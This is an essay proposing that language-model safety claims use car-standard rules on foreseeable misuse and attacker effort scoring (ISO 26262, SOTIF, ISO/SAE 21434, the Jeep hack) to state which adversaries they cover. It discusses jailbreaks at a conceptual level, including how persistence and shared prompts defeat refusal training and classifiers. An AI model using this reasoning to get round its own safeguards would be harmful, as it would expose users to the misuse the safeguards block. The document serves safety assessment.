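# Using the foreseeable misuse and attacker rating rules of car safety standards to state which adversaries a language model safety claim covers

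## Why a safety claim must name its adversary, and what three car standards cover

A safety claim states that the risk from a system is acceptable under stated conditions. Developers make such claims about language models, which are programs that, after training on a very large body of text, can continue whatever text a user gives them. People use these programs to write code or to explain chemistry, and some of that chemistry could help a malicious user cause harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop users from getting harmful help. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run a separate program called a classifier over the conversation to catch what the model fails to refuse, and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful help from the model despite the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for almost any request.

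No test result counts clearly for or against the claim "This model will not help build a weapon," because the claim leaves out who is trying, what they have to work with and how long they keep going. Suppose a tester types in ten blunt requests, gets ten refusals and reports that the claim holds. A team of chemists and hackers then spends six months on the same model and gets a usable answer. The developer can reply that the claim was never meant to cover such a team, and the wording allows that. A critic can just as fairly say that one usable answer, given to anyone at any time, refutes the claim, though by that standard it is hard to see how any developer could make it.

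An attacker's persistence alone can decide whether a safety claim is true. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Someone who gives up after ten tries has about a 1% chance of success, and someone who runs 5,000 tries from a script has a chance of over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals, which raises their odds, and developers ban accounts, which lowers them. Still, nobody can judge the claim from the block rate alone, because its truth also depends on *n*, which varies with the attacker.

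Such facts belong in the scope clause, the part of a safety claim that states which actors, uses and resources it covers and which it leaves out. The clause matters more once a developer has to back the claim with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reviews how several standards define the term. In UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", a limit that goes back to the British defence standard Def Stan 00-56. A car's environment is roads, weather and traffic, while a language model's is mostly the people who type into it. Some of those people are hostile, so a safety case that leaves them out omits a good part of the model's environment.

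Car safety standards specify which human behaviour a design must allow for and how to rate the effort an attack requires. These rules are established practice for cars, but nobody appears to have published work applying them to safety claims about language models, so each step in applying them here is a proposal.

### One crash, three standards

Suppose a car brakes hard on a clear motorway and the car behind hits it. A chip in the brake controller may have failed. The chip may have worked, but the camera mistook a road sign for a stopped vehicle. Or someone may have broken into the car's network and sent the brake command. The damage is the same in each case, but preventing it takes different engineering, and carmakers have a separate standard for each cause.

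ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and published the first edition in 2011 for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The current edition, which includes ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles. Engineers assign each safety requirement one of four integrity levels, from A to D, with D the most stringent. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) does not address the "nominal performance" of electronics that work. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard therefore assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A revision is well advanced. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went out for a 12-week ballot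 on 14 October 2026, and BSI's *AUE/32/1*, a committee page of the British standards body, lists Parts 7, 8 and 9 as open for public comment from the same day.

The misread road sign falls under ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2022) gives nearly the same example, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, although no part of it is broken. The standard covers hazards from what ISO calls functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification (it omits an uncommon road sign) or limits of the technology (a sensor has a limited range). ISO adds that these problems are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. The language model counterpart is a harmful answer from software with no bug in it.

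The June 2022 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) replaced a 2019 specification, extended the coverage to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the period after release. A study of the working draft for the next edition began on 3 July 2026. The draft's scope still excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate action that clearly violates the system's intended use.

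ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the intruder. ISO wrote it jointly with SAE International, an association of engineers, and it replaced an SAE document from 2016. The standard defines an attacker as a person, group or organisation that carries out an attack path, which is a set of deliberate actions. Engineers rate each path by how easily someone could carry it out. The standard applies to vehicles in series production and excludes prototypes and back-end servers, although engineers may take servers into account.

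Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on a second edition to begin in 2026 and take three years or more, with no change in scope. Krzeszewski is a co-convener of the working group, so this forecast is about as good as any, and it would keep the 2021 text current until about 2029. Work on companion documents is moving faster. BSI lists a technical report on cybersecurity verification and validation as published on 25 November 2026, and lists a specification on assurance levels and "targeted attack feasibility" as being at the approval stage.

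ISO standards are voluntary, and SAE's rules describe the use of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, as "entirely voluntary". But a carmaker that skipped it would have to satisfy an auditor by some other route, because UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, ties the approval of a vehicle type to the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK approval authority VCA, advises that the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard. The UN's interpretation document for the regulation also refers to the standard, according to meeting minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. For mass-produced cars and goods vehicles, the EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

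### Dividing the causes before arguing about them

In the introduction to SOTIF, ISO maps the possible causes of a hazardous event to the standards that deal with them. Slightly shortened, the mapping looks like this:

| Source of hazard | Cause of the hazardous event | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| System | Faults in electrical or electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| System | Functional insufficiencies | ISO 21448 |
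| System | Poor design of the controls and displays, leaving the user confused, overloaded or inattentive | ISO 21448; a European statement of principles |
| System | Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| System | The technology itself, such as eye damage from a laser sensor | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
| External | Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 |
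| External | Attack on the vehicle's security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| External | Active infrastructure, other vehicles' communications and external systems | ISO 21448; ISO 20077; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 |
| External | Surroundings, such as weather or electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448; ISO 26262; several others |

The rows list causes, not kinds of harm. A team that has to show its car will not brake for no reason must split the question by cause, because each cause needs its own evidence: failure rates for the chip, road scenarios for the camera, and attack effort for the intruder. Evidence for one cause does not carry over to another. A million kilometres without a misread sign does not show how hard it is to break into the car's network. Likewise, a low rate of harmful answers across ordinary conversations is weak evidence about how a language model responds to skilled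 jailbreakers, since hardly anyone in those conversations was trying to jailbreak the model.

Foreseeable misuse falls under two standards, and one kind of person has no row. Somebody who deliberately drives a sound car into a crowd has exploited no security vulnerability, so the attack row does not fit. SOTIF also excludes this person's act, which it classes as feature abuse. Carmakers can tolerate this gap, which criminal law and bollards partly fill, but deliberate misuse of a working product is close to the central case for a language model. A person who types in a plain request for weapon instructions has hacked nothing and is using the product in the ordinary way.

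The mapping also misses some harms because nobody thought of them. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency crews, at least 55 times by an early count and 74 by a later one from the fire department. Often the vehicle had stopped to avoid the risk of a crash, roughly as its designers intended. No one could show definitively that a person came to harm, but a robotaxi blocking a fire engine is a safety problem, and the existing vocabulary mainly covers other types of loss. A first list of causes for language models would probably have similar gaps.

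### Unreasonable risk

None of the three standards requires zero risk. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". SOTIF adopts both definitions. Neither definition includes a number, and the threshold varies with the context and with what a society accepts. Manufacturers set the number themselves, as an acceptance criterion. ISO gives the example of a rate of one accident per a given number of kilometres, which a manufacturer derives from traffic statistics.

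Regulators also use the phrase "unreasonable risk". The US road safety agency, NHTSA, takes enforcement action over a "defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety" (quoted by Koopman and Widen). The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, call for manufacturer documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation is built around a safety-case approach. Regulators who can keep a vehicle off the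 road now read carmakers' arguments about unreasonable risk.

In the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE express risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact, so feasibility replaces probability. The likely reason is that engineers can measure how often a chip fails, while an attacker picks the time and the target. Engineers can still estimate how hard an attack is, but only for a given level of skill, time and equipment. This substitution is probably the most useful thing a language model developer could borrow from the car industry, because nobody can estimate well how likely misuse is, but a test team can make a decent attempt at estimating how much effort it would take. A cybersecurity claim in the standard is a statement about a risk, and it can include the carmaker's justification for retaining that risk.

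Koopman and Widen complain that carmakers tend to assess hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the net risk of the whole system. UL 4600 strongly recommends doing so. Both complaints apply to language models with little change. A developer who excludes twenty groups of attackers from a claim, each for a sensible reason, could leave a large total risk that nobody has assessed.

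The other complaint is about limits that nobody enforces. Safety engineers have long confined their claims to defined operating conditions and relied on a human to keep within them, such as a pilot who stays out of a storm. An autonomous vehicle has no such human, so Koopman and Widen argue that enforcing the limits must be part of the definition of safety. By the same reasoning, a safety claim that covers a model only when it is used by vetted researchers is worth little unless the developer actually vets them.

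Carmakers' habit of dividing causes first suggests an order of work for anyone writing or judging a safety claim about a language model. The first step is to sort the people who might misuse the model, since a bored teenager and a paid intrusion team pose different problems and call for different evidence. The second is to score them by the effort and resources they can bring. Only then does the developer write the scope clause, which should state its exclusions as plainly as its inclusions. The next step is to test the claim against the adversary it names, even where a weaker one would be cheaper to hire. After that, the developer has to defend the exclusions to regulators and courts, who had no part in choosing them.

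## How ISO 26262 and SOTIF define foreseeable misuse

Foreseeable misuse is a general idea in product safety and is not specific to cars. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers usually known as Guide 51, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". An example is standing on a chair to change a light bulb, which is predictable even though the maker meant the chair for sitting. Intended use is use that follows the information supplied with the product or, where there is none, common practice.

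The definition covers every type of user, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities, so a supplier cannot assume a careful adult. It does not mention motive. ISO/IEC say designers should consider known, predictable behaviour despite suppliers' usual complaint that customers do not use the product as they should. Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the product, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions, which people may not follow.

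### How an inattentive driver changes an ISO 26262 rating

Under ISO 26262, misuse matters only in combination with a fault. In the hazard analysis set out in Part 3 of the standard, engineers list the ways the system could malfunction and the situations in which people drive the car, then combine the two lists. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* that the driving situations represent foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

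The combinations multiply quickly, even for a vehicle with a narrow job. One research team followed the instructions closely for a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Several were effectively duplicates, because an inaccurate map position, a misread lane marking and a faulty steering signal can all send the vehicle into the wrong lane. Graubohm and colleagues therefore start from what an onlooker would see the vehicle do wrong, such as failing to brake or veering off course, which leaves fewer combinations to examine. Testers of language models can similarly list either jailbreaks, which are unlimited in number, or the harmful answers that jailbreakers want.

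Engineers then rate each hazardous scenario on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the driving situation is.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the driver or anyone else can still avoid the harm. C1 means "simply controllable", and C3 means difficult or impossible to control.

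A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an integrity level. When every rating is at least 1, this is equivalent to adding them: a total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) assessed, for the US agency NHTSA, a system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. Together with automatic speed control, lane centering makes a Level 2 system, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at once. Becker and colleagues doubted that drivers would always be ready, so they rated each hazard of a Level 2 car twice, once with an engaged driver and once with an inattentive one. They treated the inattention as foreseeable misuse.

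In one of the study's 48 driving scenarios, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when the system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits something solid. Severity is S3 because people may die. Exposure is E4 because such driving makes up more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability is C3 because an inattentive driver is unlikely to regain control, and the total of 10 gives level D. In the appendices, NHTSA rates the same scenario with an engaged driver. Severity and exposure stay the same, but controllability is C1, so the total falls to 8, which gives level B.

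For each hazard, the engineers keep the worst rating from any scenario. The results for a Level 2 car were as follows:

| Hazard | Engaged driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| System steers too little and the car leaves its lane or the road | B | D |
| System steers too much and the car leaves its lane or the road | D | D |
| Lane centering cuts out unexpectedly | B | D |
| Driver and system mishandle the transfer of control | B | D |
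| Lane centering impedes other vehicle systems | B | D |

Excessive steering gets ASIL D in both columns because the driver's attention hardly helps. NHTSA's appendices rate controllability at C3 even for an engaged driver when the system steers the car out of its lane.

Once the analysts had accepted inattention as foreseeable, they rated the hazard as if the driver were inattentive, so they did not need to estimate how many drivers stop paying attention. The exposure rating counts all time on fast divided highways, including time when the driver is awake and watching. This method gives a rare misuse the same weight as a common one, so the rating depends heavily on the initial decision to call the misuse foreseeable.

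The companion report *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) sets out the evidence for that decision. It cites several reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems. In simulator experiments, less than an hour of automated driving slowed drivers' braking response by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. One study found that a disengaged driver took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, while others suggested that drivers took about ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 300 metres in ten. The report also cites the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908, under which people perform worse when a task demands too little of them, as well as when it demands too much.

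Taking the misuse into account changes the design as well as the rating. A faulty lane centering system can switch itself off if the driver is engaged, but if the driver is inattentive it has to keep steering until they are ready or bring the car to a stop, which may require duplicate parts. Brewer and colleagues suggest presuming that drivers are not engaged unless a reliable mechanism verifies that they are, and they add that this mechanism would need its own safety assessment. Locomotives carry devices that check that the engineer is alert, cutting the throttle and applying the brakes unless the engineer responds to a regular prompt, typically within 30 seconds. These devices have prevented many accidents, but some engineers learned to press the button in a light sleep.

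### Direct and indirect misuse in SOTIF

Graubohm and colleagues point out that an analysis confined to malfunctions will miss the misuse of a car that is working correctly, which falls under SOTIF. In definition 3.17, ISO describes misuse as usage "in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". That wording alone would cover almost anything, but the notes to the definition narrow it.

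According to one note, misuse can come from overconfidence in the system. Other notes classify misuse by its causal role. Direct misuse can set off the hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is a driver who switches on a highway function in town, where the car does not detect or react to a stop sign. Such misuse is a potential triggering condition, a circumstance that may activate a weakness in the design. Engineers drop the word "potential" once they establish that the misuse can contribute to the hazardous behaviour. The misuse may cause that behaviour only in combination with other circumstances. For example, the highway function might cause no trouble in town until the car reaches a stop sign.

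Indirect misuse makes a car's hazardous behaviour harder to control or the resulting accident worse, but it cannot cause that behaviour. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 system with known perception problems is steering, and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car drives itself. The sleeping driver reduces controllability and the unbuckled passenger increases severity, both of which ISO 26262 rates.

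An action counts as misuse whether or not a safeguard works. Switching on a system outside the conditions in the user manual is direct misuse even if the car can detect its location and block activation. A driver who falls asleep is misusing the car even if a monitoring system detects it and sounds an alarm. This keeps the misuse on the engineers' list after they have built a safeguard against it. Otherwise a carmaker could fit a camera and treat the problem as solved without studying how often the camera fails.

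SOTIF treats a failure to catch misuse as a flaw in the car. A functional insufficiency can leave the car unable to "prevent or detect and mitigate" foreseeable misuse. ISO illustrates this with a Level 2 highway assistant that has a camera pointed at the driver. Some condition activates a weakness in the sensors that watch the road, so the car follows a wrong path. A different condition activates a weakness in the driver camera, so the car fails to detect that the driver is inattentive. In this example, harm occurs only if the car follows the wrong path while the driver is inattentive and the camera fails to detect it.

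The benefit of such a design depends on whether its failures are independent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the car takes a wrong path once in 10,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5% of the time, and the camera misses one inattentive driver in ten. If these events are independent, all three coincide once in 10,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) hours, or once in 2 million. If low sun instead causes every wrong path and also blinds the camera, the camera never helps when it is needed, and the rate rises to once in 200,000 hours. Developers who stack safeguards on a language model face the same problem if one jailbreak defeats both the refusal training and the classifier.

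### Finding misuse and testing for it

Clause 7.3.4 of SOTIF covers analysing direct and indirect misuse, and clause 8.3.5 covers addressing it. Both are part of a longer process in which engineers identify the hazards and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. They then look for weaknesses in the design and conditions that could trigger them, including misuse, and judge whether the car's response is acceptable. If it is not, they change the design and update the specification. The measures in clause 8 also include modifying the system, restricting the function and handing over authority. For example, a carmaker worried about drivers using a highway function in town could use map data to stop it from starting there. For the sleeping driver, it could fit a camera and an alarm.

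An annex to SOTIF offers an example method for identifying misuse with guidewords, which are prompts for imagining how a driver could go wrong. In *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025) built a simulator test around two guidewords, "false recognition" (the driver perceives the surroundings wrongly) and "misjudgement" (the driver chooses the wrong action). From these they derived two ways a driver could mishandle a request to take over, which are responding late and taking over but steering too little. Either could let the car drift out of its lane.

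The scenario is a two-lane, one-way highway in clear daylight and light traffic, on a stretch without lane markings. The automated car moves left, overtakes a vehicle and moves back. When it reaches its limits, it sounds an alert and shows a message, and the driver takes over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If the driver does nothing, the car keeps to its lane and stops at the side of the road. The simulator did not move, and it used a consumer gaming wheel and pedals connected to driving simulation software.

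Patel and colleagues show how to get from a guideword to a repeatable test, but they give no evidence about drivers. They report no participant count, takeover times or lane departure count. In the abstract they write that the implementation and testing "ensure reasonable usage of the system", but in the conclusion they concede that they have not evaluated their approach to misuse, and they describe the setup as a demonstration. Takeover times from even thirty drivers would have been better evidence of whether the misuse is foreseeable and whether the alert prevents it.

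### Deliberate misuse, in cars and in medicine

The first note to ISO's definition 3.17 excludes deliberate alterations to the system and use "with the intention to cause harm". The standard therefore covers neither a driver who rewires the lane centering system nor one who deliberately drives into a crowd. Both exclusions are in addition to the one for feature abuse, which applies only where a deliberate act "clearly" violates the intended use.

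As well as accidents and lapses, SOTIF's definition of misuse covers some people who break the rules on purpose, provided that they mean no harm, leave the system unaltered and do not "clearly" violate its intended use. ISO counts unbuckling a seat belt as misuse, for example, though passengers seldom do it by mistake. A driver who switches on a highway function in town may also know what the manual says.

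The word "clearly" leaves room for argument. Suppose a driver who wants a rest, and has no wish to hurt anyone, hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. An engineer could call this indirect misuse, because the effect is much like that of falling asleep, but could also call the weight an alteration to the system or the whole trick feature abuse. The definitions do not settle which label applies. The carmaker has an interest in the answer, because SOTIF requires its engineers to address foreseeable misuse but does not require them to address feature abuse.

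Makers of medical devices use a wider definition. The entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse* in the terminology database of ISS, the Serbian standards body, has almost the same wording as Guide 51, but a note adds that the misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, attributes the definition to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for such devices. The institute's example is a patient who shares a lancet for drawing blood with family members, although the instructions say that each lancet is for single use. The patient does this on purpose, and the manufacturer must still include the case in its risk analysis.

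A second medical standard, IEC 62366-1 on device usability, comes closer to SOTIF. It excludes "abnormal use", meaning conscious acts that violate normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control through the user interface. The standard's examples include sabotage and intentional disregard of safety information. Johner Institute, a consultancy, adds the example of a hospital technician who disables a ventilator's alarms. But it holds that ISO 14971 still covers abnormal use if it is foreseeable, which, taken literally, would include foreseeable sabotage. This is only one consultancy's interpretation, and its worked cases involve convenience and carelessness, so it is less certain that device makers plan for users who want to hurt someone.

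The exclusion of harmful intent from foreseeable misuse is a drafting choice in SOTIF. The Guide 51 definition does not contain it, and ISO 14971 expressly allows for intentional misuse. A language model developer who borrows the idea of foreseeable misuse can therefore drop the exclusion.

### What counts as "reasonably" foreseeable

It is often easier to establish whether a misuse deliberately breaks the rules than whether it was reasonable to expect. Definition 3.17 in SOTIF explains "misuse" but sets no threshold for "reasonably foreseeable". Guide 51 uses "readily predictable", which also requires judgement. ISO/IEC do say that the prediction should come from the "collective experience of the end user population", and they list the kinds of information a standards committee needs, such as accident data, recall histories, studies of human behaviour and feedback from users. They also warn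 that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily mean a low risk.

The Johner Institute proposes two conflicting tests for whether misuse is reasonably foreseeable. It says that no clear line separates predictable from unpredictable behaviour and that the probability of the act is crucial, but also that an act which has happened once would have to count as reasonably foreseeable. Its own example of unforeseeable misuse is a surgeon who uses a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental microsurgery on the nervous system. Under the second test, that misuse becomes foreseeable as soon as one surgeon has tried it. This test is easy to apply, but it would be nearly useless for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because almost every imaginable misuse will have happened at least once. A probability test avoids this problem, but someone has to choose a threshold and find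 the data to apply it.

New products have no collective experience to consult. The lane centering analysts had a mild form of this problem, so they drew on older jobs in which a person watches a machine. Besides the railway engineers, they looked at airline pilots and control room operators, who lose track of a process when they have too little to do. Brewer and colleagues acknowledged that there was no definitive evidence that lane centering significantly increased crashes through complacency, and thought the systems' poor performance might be one reason. In a magazine's test of several luxury cars, the systems cut out at least once per mile on average over a 50-mile course, and drivers apparently did not trust them enough to look away for long. Drivers would pay less attention with a more reliable system. A carmaker that waited for crash statistics would therefore have collected them from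 cars in which drivers had little chance to become complacent, and would have underestimated the misuse of the better cars that followed.

The manufacturer usually makes this judgement, and it also holds much of the evidence, such as complaints, repair records and data from cars on the road. A finding that some misuse is foreseeable costs it money. In the lane centering study, the finding raised four of the five hazards by two integrity levels. The analysts in that study worked for a government agency and had no car to sell, but the finding still depended on their opinion. Becker and colleagues report that the analysts "agreed" that a Level 2 driver may not always be able to take over immediately. A carmaker's team could have read the same studies and agreed on the opposite, and the definitions alone would not have proved it wrong. ISO/IEC advise standards committees to consider recording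 a brief rationale for their decisions. If manufacturers did the same for every misuse they dismissed as unforeseeable, an outsider could at least check which evidence they had used and how old it was.

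## How ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attacker's capability

SOTIF excludes people who intend harm, so attacks on a car's electronics fall under ISO/SAE 21434. In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), engineers list the ways an attack could proceed and rate how much effort each would take.

### From an asset to a risk value

The procedure starts with assets, things of value that an attacker could compromise. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) uses the example of the messages that control a car's brakes. These messages need integrity, meaning nobody should be able to forge or alter them. Engineers then describe a damage scenario, the harm that follows if integrity fails. Here the car brakes fully at high speed, against the driver's wishes, and collides with another vehicle. The threat scenario is the cause of that harm. In this example,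 someone sends forged brake messages over the car's internal network. Engineers then look for attack paths that lead to the threat scenario. One path might start at the diagnostic socket in the cabin and another at the car's mobile connection.

Engineers rate the damage and the path separately. They rate impact in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each on four levels from negligible to severe. The safety levels follow the S0 to S3 severity scale in ISO 26262, so a crash that could kill someone is severe. Feasibility runs from very low to high. A matrix then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the example matrix from the standard:

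| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Finally, engineers decide how to treat the risk. They can avoid it by removing its source, which typically means the car loses a feature. They can reduce it with a security measure, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it.

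Engineers never have to name an attacker in this procedure. ISO/SAE describe the analysis as exploring what "abstract adversarial actors with malicious intent" might do. By contrast, CySeMoL, an older modelling language for industrial control systems, assumed a professional penetration tester with exactly one week, according to *Risk Assessment Graphs*. Its results therefore applied to that tester and did not show what a team with a month could do. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers can rate both an attack that takes an afternoon and one that takes a year, but anyone who wants to know which attackers the car can withstand has to work it out from the ratings.

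Several attack paths often lead to the same threat scenario, and in the standard's example the scenario gets the rating of the easiest path. A strong defence on one path achieves little while an easier one stays open. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the example of a secret key that an attacker could recover by measuring a chip's power consumption in a laboratory. If the manufacturer has left a debug port open, the attacker can read the key through it instead. Engineers should therefore close the port first and then reassess the laboratory attack, because it may now be the easiest path left.

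Methods vary more in how they rate a path with several steps. *Risk Assessment Graphs* adds up the points for all the steps. Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that EVITA, an earlier research project on the security of car networks, gave the whole path the rating of its hardest step. If a path has two steps worth 12 points each on the scale described below, each step rates as high feasibility, so the path does too under EVITA's rule. Adding the points gives 24, which rates as low feasibility.

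### Points for effort

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. Its Annex G gives three example methods, and the most detailed of them adds up points for the effort that an attack needs, known as the attack potential. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Breier and Hou and *Risk Assessment Graphs* print the same points:

| Factor | Levels (points) |
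|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), over 6 months (19) |
| Specialist expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

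| Attack feasibility | Total points |
|---|---|
| Very low | 25 and above |
| Low | 20 to 24 |
| Medium | 14 to 19 |
| High | 13 or fewer |

A harder attack gets more points and so a lower feasibility rating. Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness and to develop and apply the attack. The window of opportunity measures how long the attacker needs access to the car, and under what conditions. Bespoke equipment must be specially made.

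ISO/IEC 18045 uses the same totals to describe how capable an attacker has to be. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list five bands: basic (0 to 9), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond-high (25 or more). The car standard merges the lowest two bands and reverses the labels, so an attack that requires "high" potential has low feasibility. Because both ratings come from the same totals, a feasibility rating can be translated back into a statement about attackers. A car whose easiest attack path scores 20 should withstand anyone of up to moderate attack potential, if the engineers found every path and scored each correctly.

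The points for time rise from 4 for an attack that takes up to a month to 17 for one that takes between one and six months. No other step in the table is larger than 6. An expert with specialised equipment who needs a month scores 14, which is rated medium. If the same expert needs five weeks, the score is 27. The extra week moves the rating from medium to very low, skipping low.

Other publications print a different scale for time. *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems* (Pickford, Attale and colleagues) gives 0 points for less than a week, 1 for up to a month, 4 for up to six months, 10 for up to three years and 19 for anything longer. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) prints nearly the same scale, which probably comes from a draft of the standard. Because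 the scales differ, a score means little unless its author states which table produced it.

Pickford and colleagues use their table to score an attack in which researchers duplicated the key fob of an electric car. They give it 0 points for time, 3 each for expertise and knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 7 for equipment. The total is 14, the lowest score that counts as medium. Specialists had to develop the equipment, but someone with much less skill could then use it on any unpatched fob. The 3 points for expertise are therefore a better fit for someone who repeats the attack than for the people who invented it.

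### Scoring the Jeep hack

In July 2015, *Wired* reported that security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* writer was driving it. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) reports that they also turned off the transmission. Critics had dismissed earlier car hacks because they required close physical access. Valasek and Miller (2015) answered this criticism in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* with a remote attack on an unmodified car.

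Time and expertise alone are enough to rate this attack with the attack potential method. The pair took nearly a year to find and exploit the flaw, and Levin reports that the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, had been in contact with them for the past year. That is more than six months, so time scores 19. Miller was a security engineer at Twitter and Valasek directed security intelligence at the consultancy IOActive, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. Their expertise is at least at the "expert" level, which scores 6. The total is 25, and the remaining factors of knowledge, access and equipment can only raise it, so the attack's feasibility is "very low". Even with a severe impact, the example matrix gives a risk value of 2 out of 5.

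Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles because of the attack, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*, which announces a later talk by Miller and Valasek, gives 1.5 million.

This score uses hindsight. ISO/SAE 21434 came out six years after the hack, and there is no sign that Fiat Chrysler's engineers ever rated the path this way. One success does not prove the rating wrong, since a very low feasibility is not zero and the attack did take about as much effort as the score implies. But it would be a mistake to read the score as a probability, because effort only deters people who are unwilling to make it. EVITA's list of attackers' motives includes gaining a reputation by publishing a successful hack, and someone with that motive may find a difficult target more attractive. Money was also available, as DARPA, the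 US military's research agency, had funded the pair's earlier work. Packet Storm's *We're Just At The Beginning Of The Auto Hacking Era* notes that other DARPA-funded researchers had shown the same sort of attack on television a few months before, so at least two teams had managed it.

The score also goes out of date once the researchers publish. Suppose a proficient attacker can repeat the attack in a week by following their description. (These levels are invented.) The total falls from 25 to 4, feasibility rises from very low to high, and the risk value of a severe impact rises from 2 to 5, although nobody has changed the car. Breier and Hou point out that smart card certification separates the effort of devising an attack from the effort of repeating it, while ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Jailbreaks raise the same problem, since one person can spend weeks finding a prompt that anyone else can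 paste in.

### Retaining a risk in writing

The standard lets each company decide which risk values are acceptable. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) lists this among the standard's main limits, because two companies can treat the same risk in the same part differently. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce every risk with a value of 3 or more. Under that policy, a carmaker could have retained the Jeep risk, which had a value of 2.

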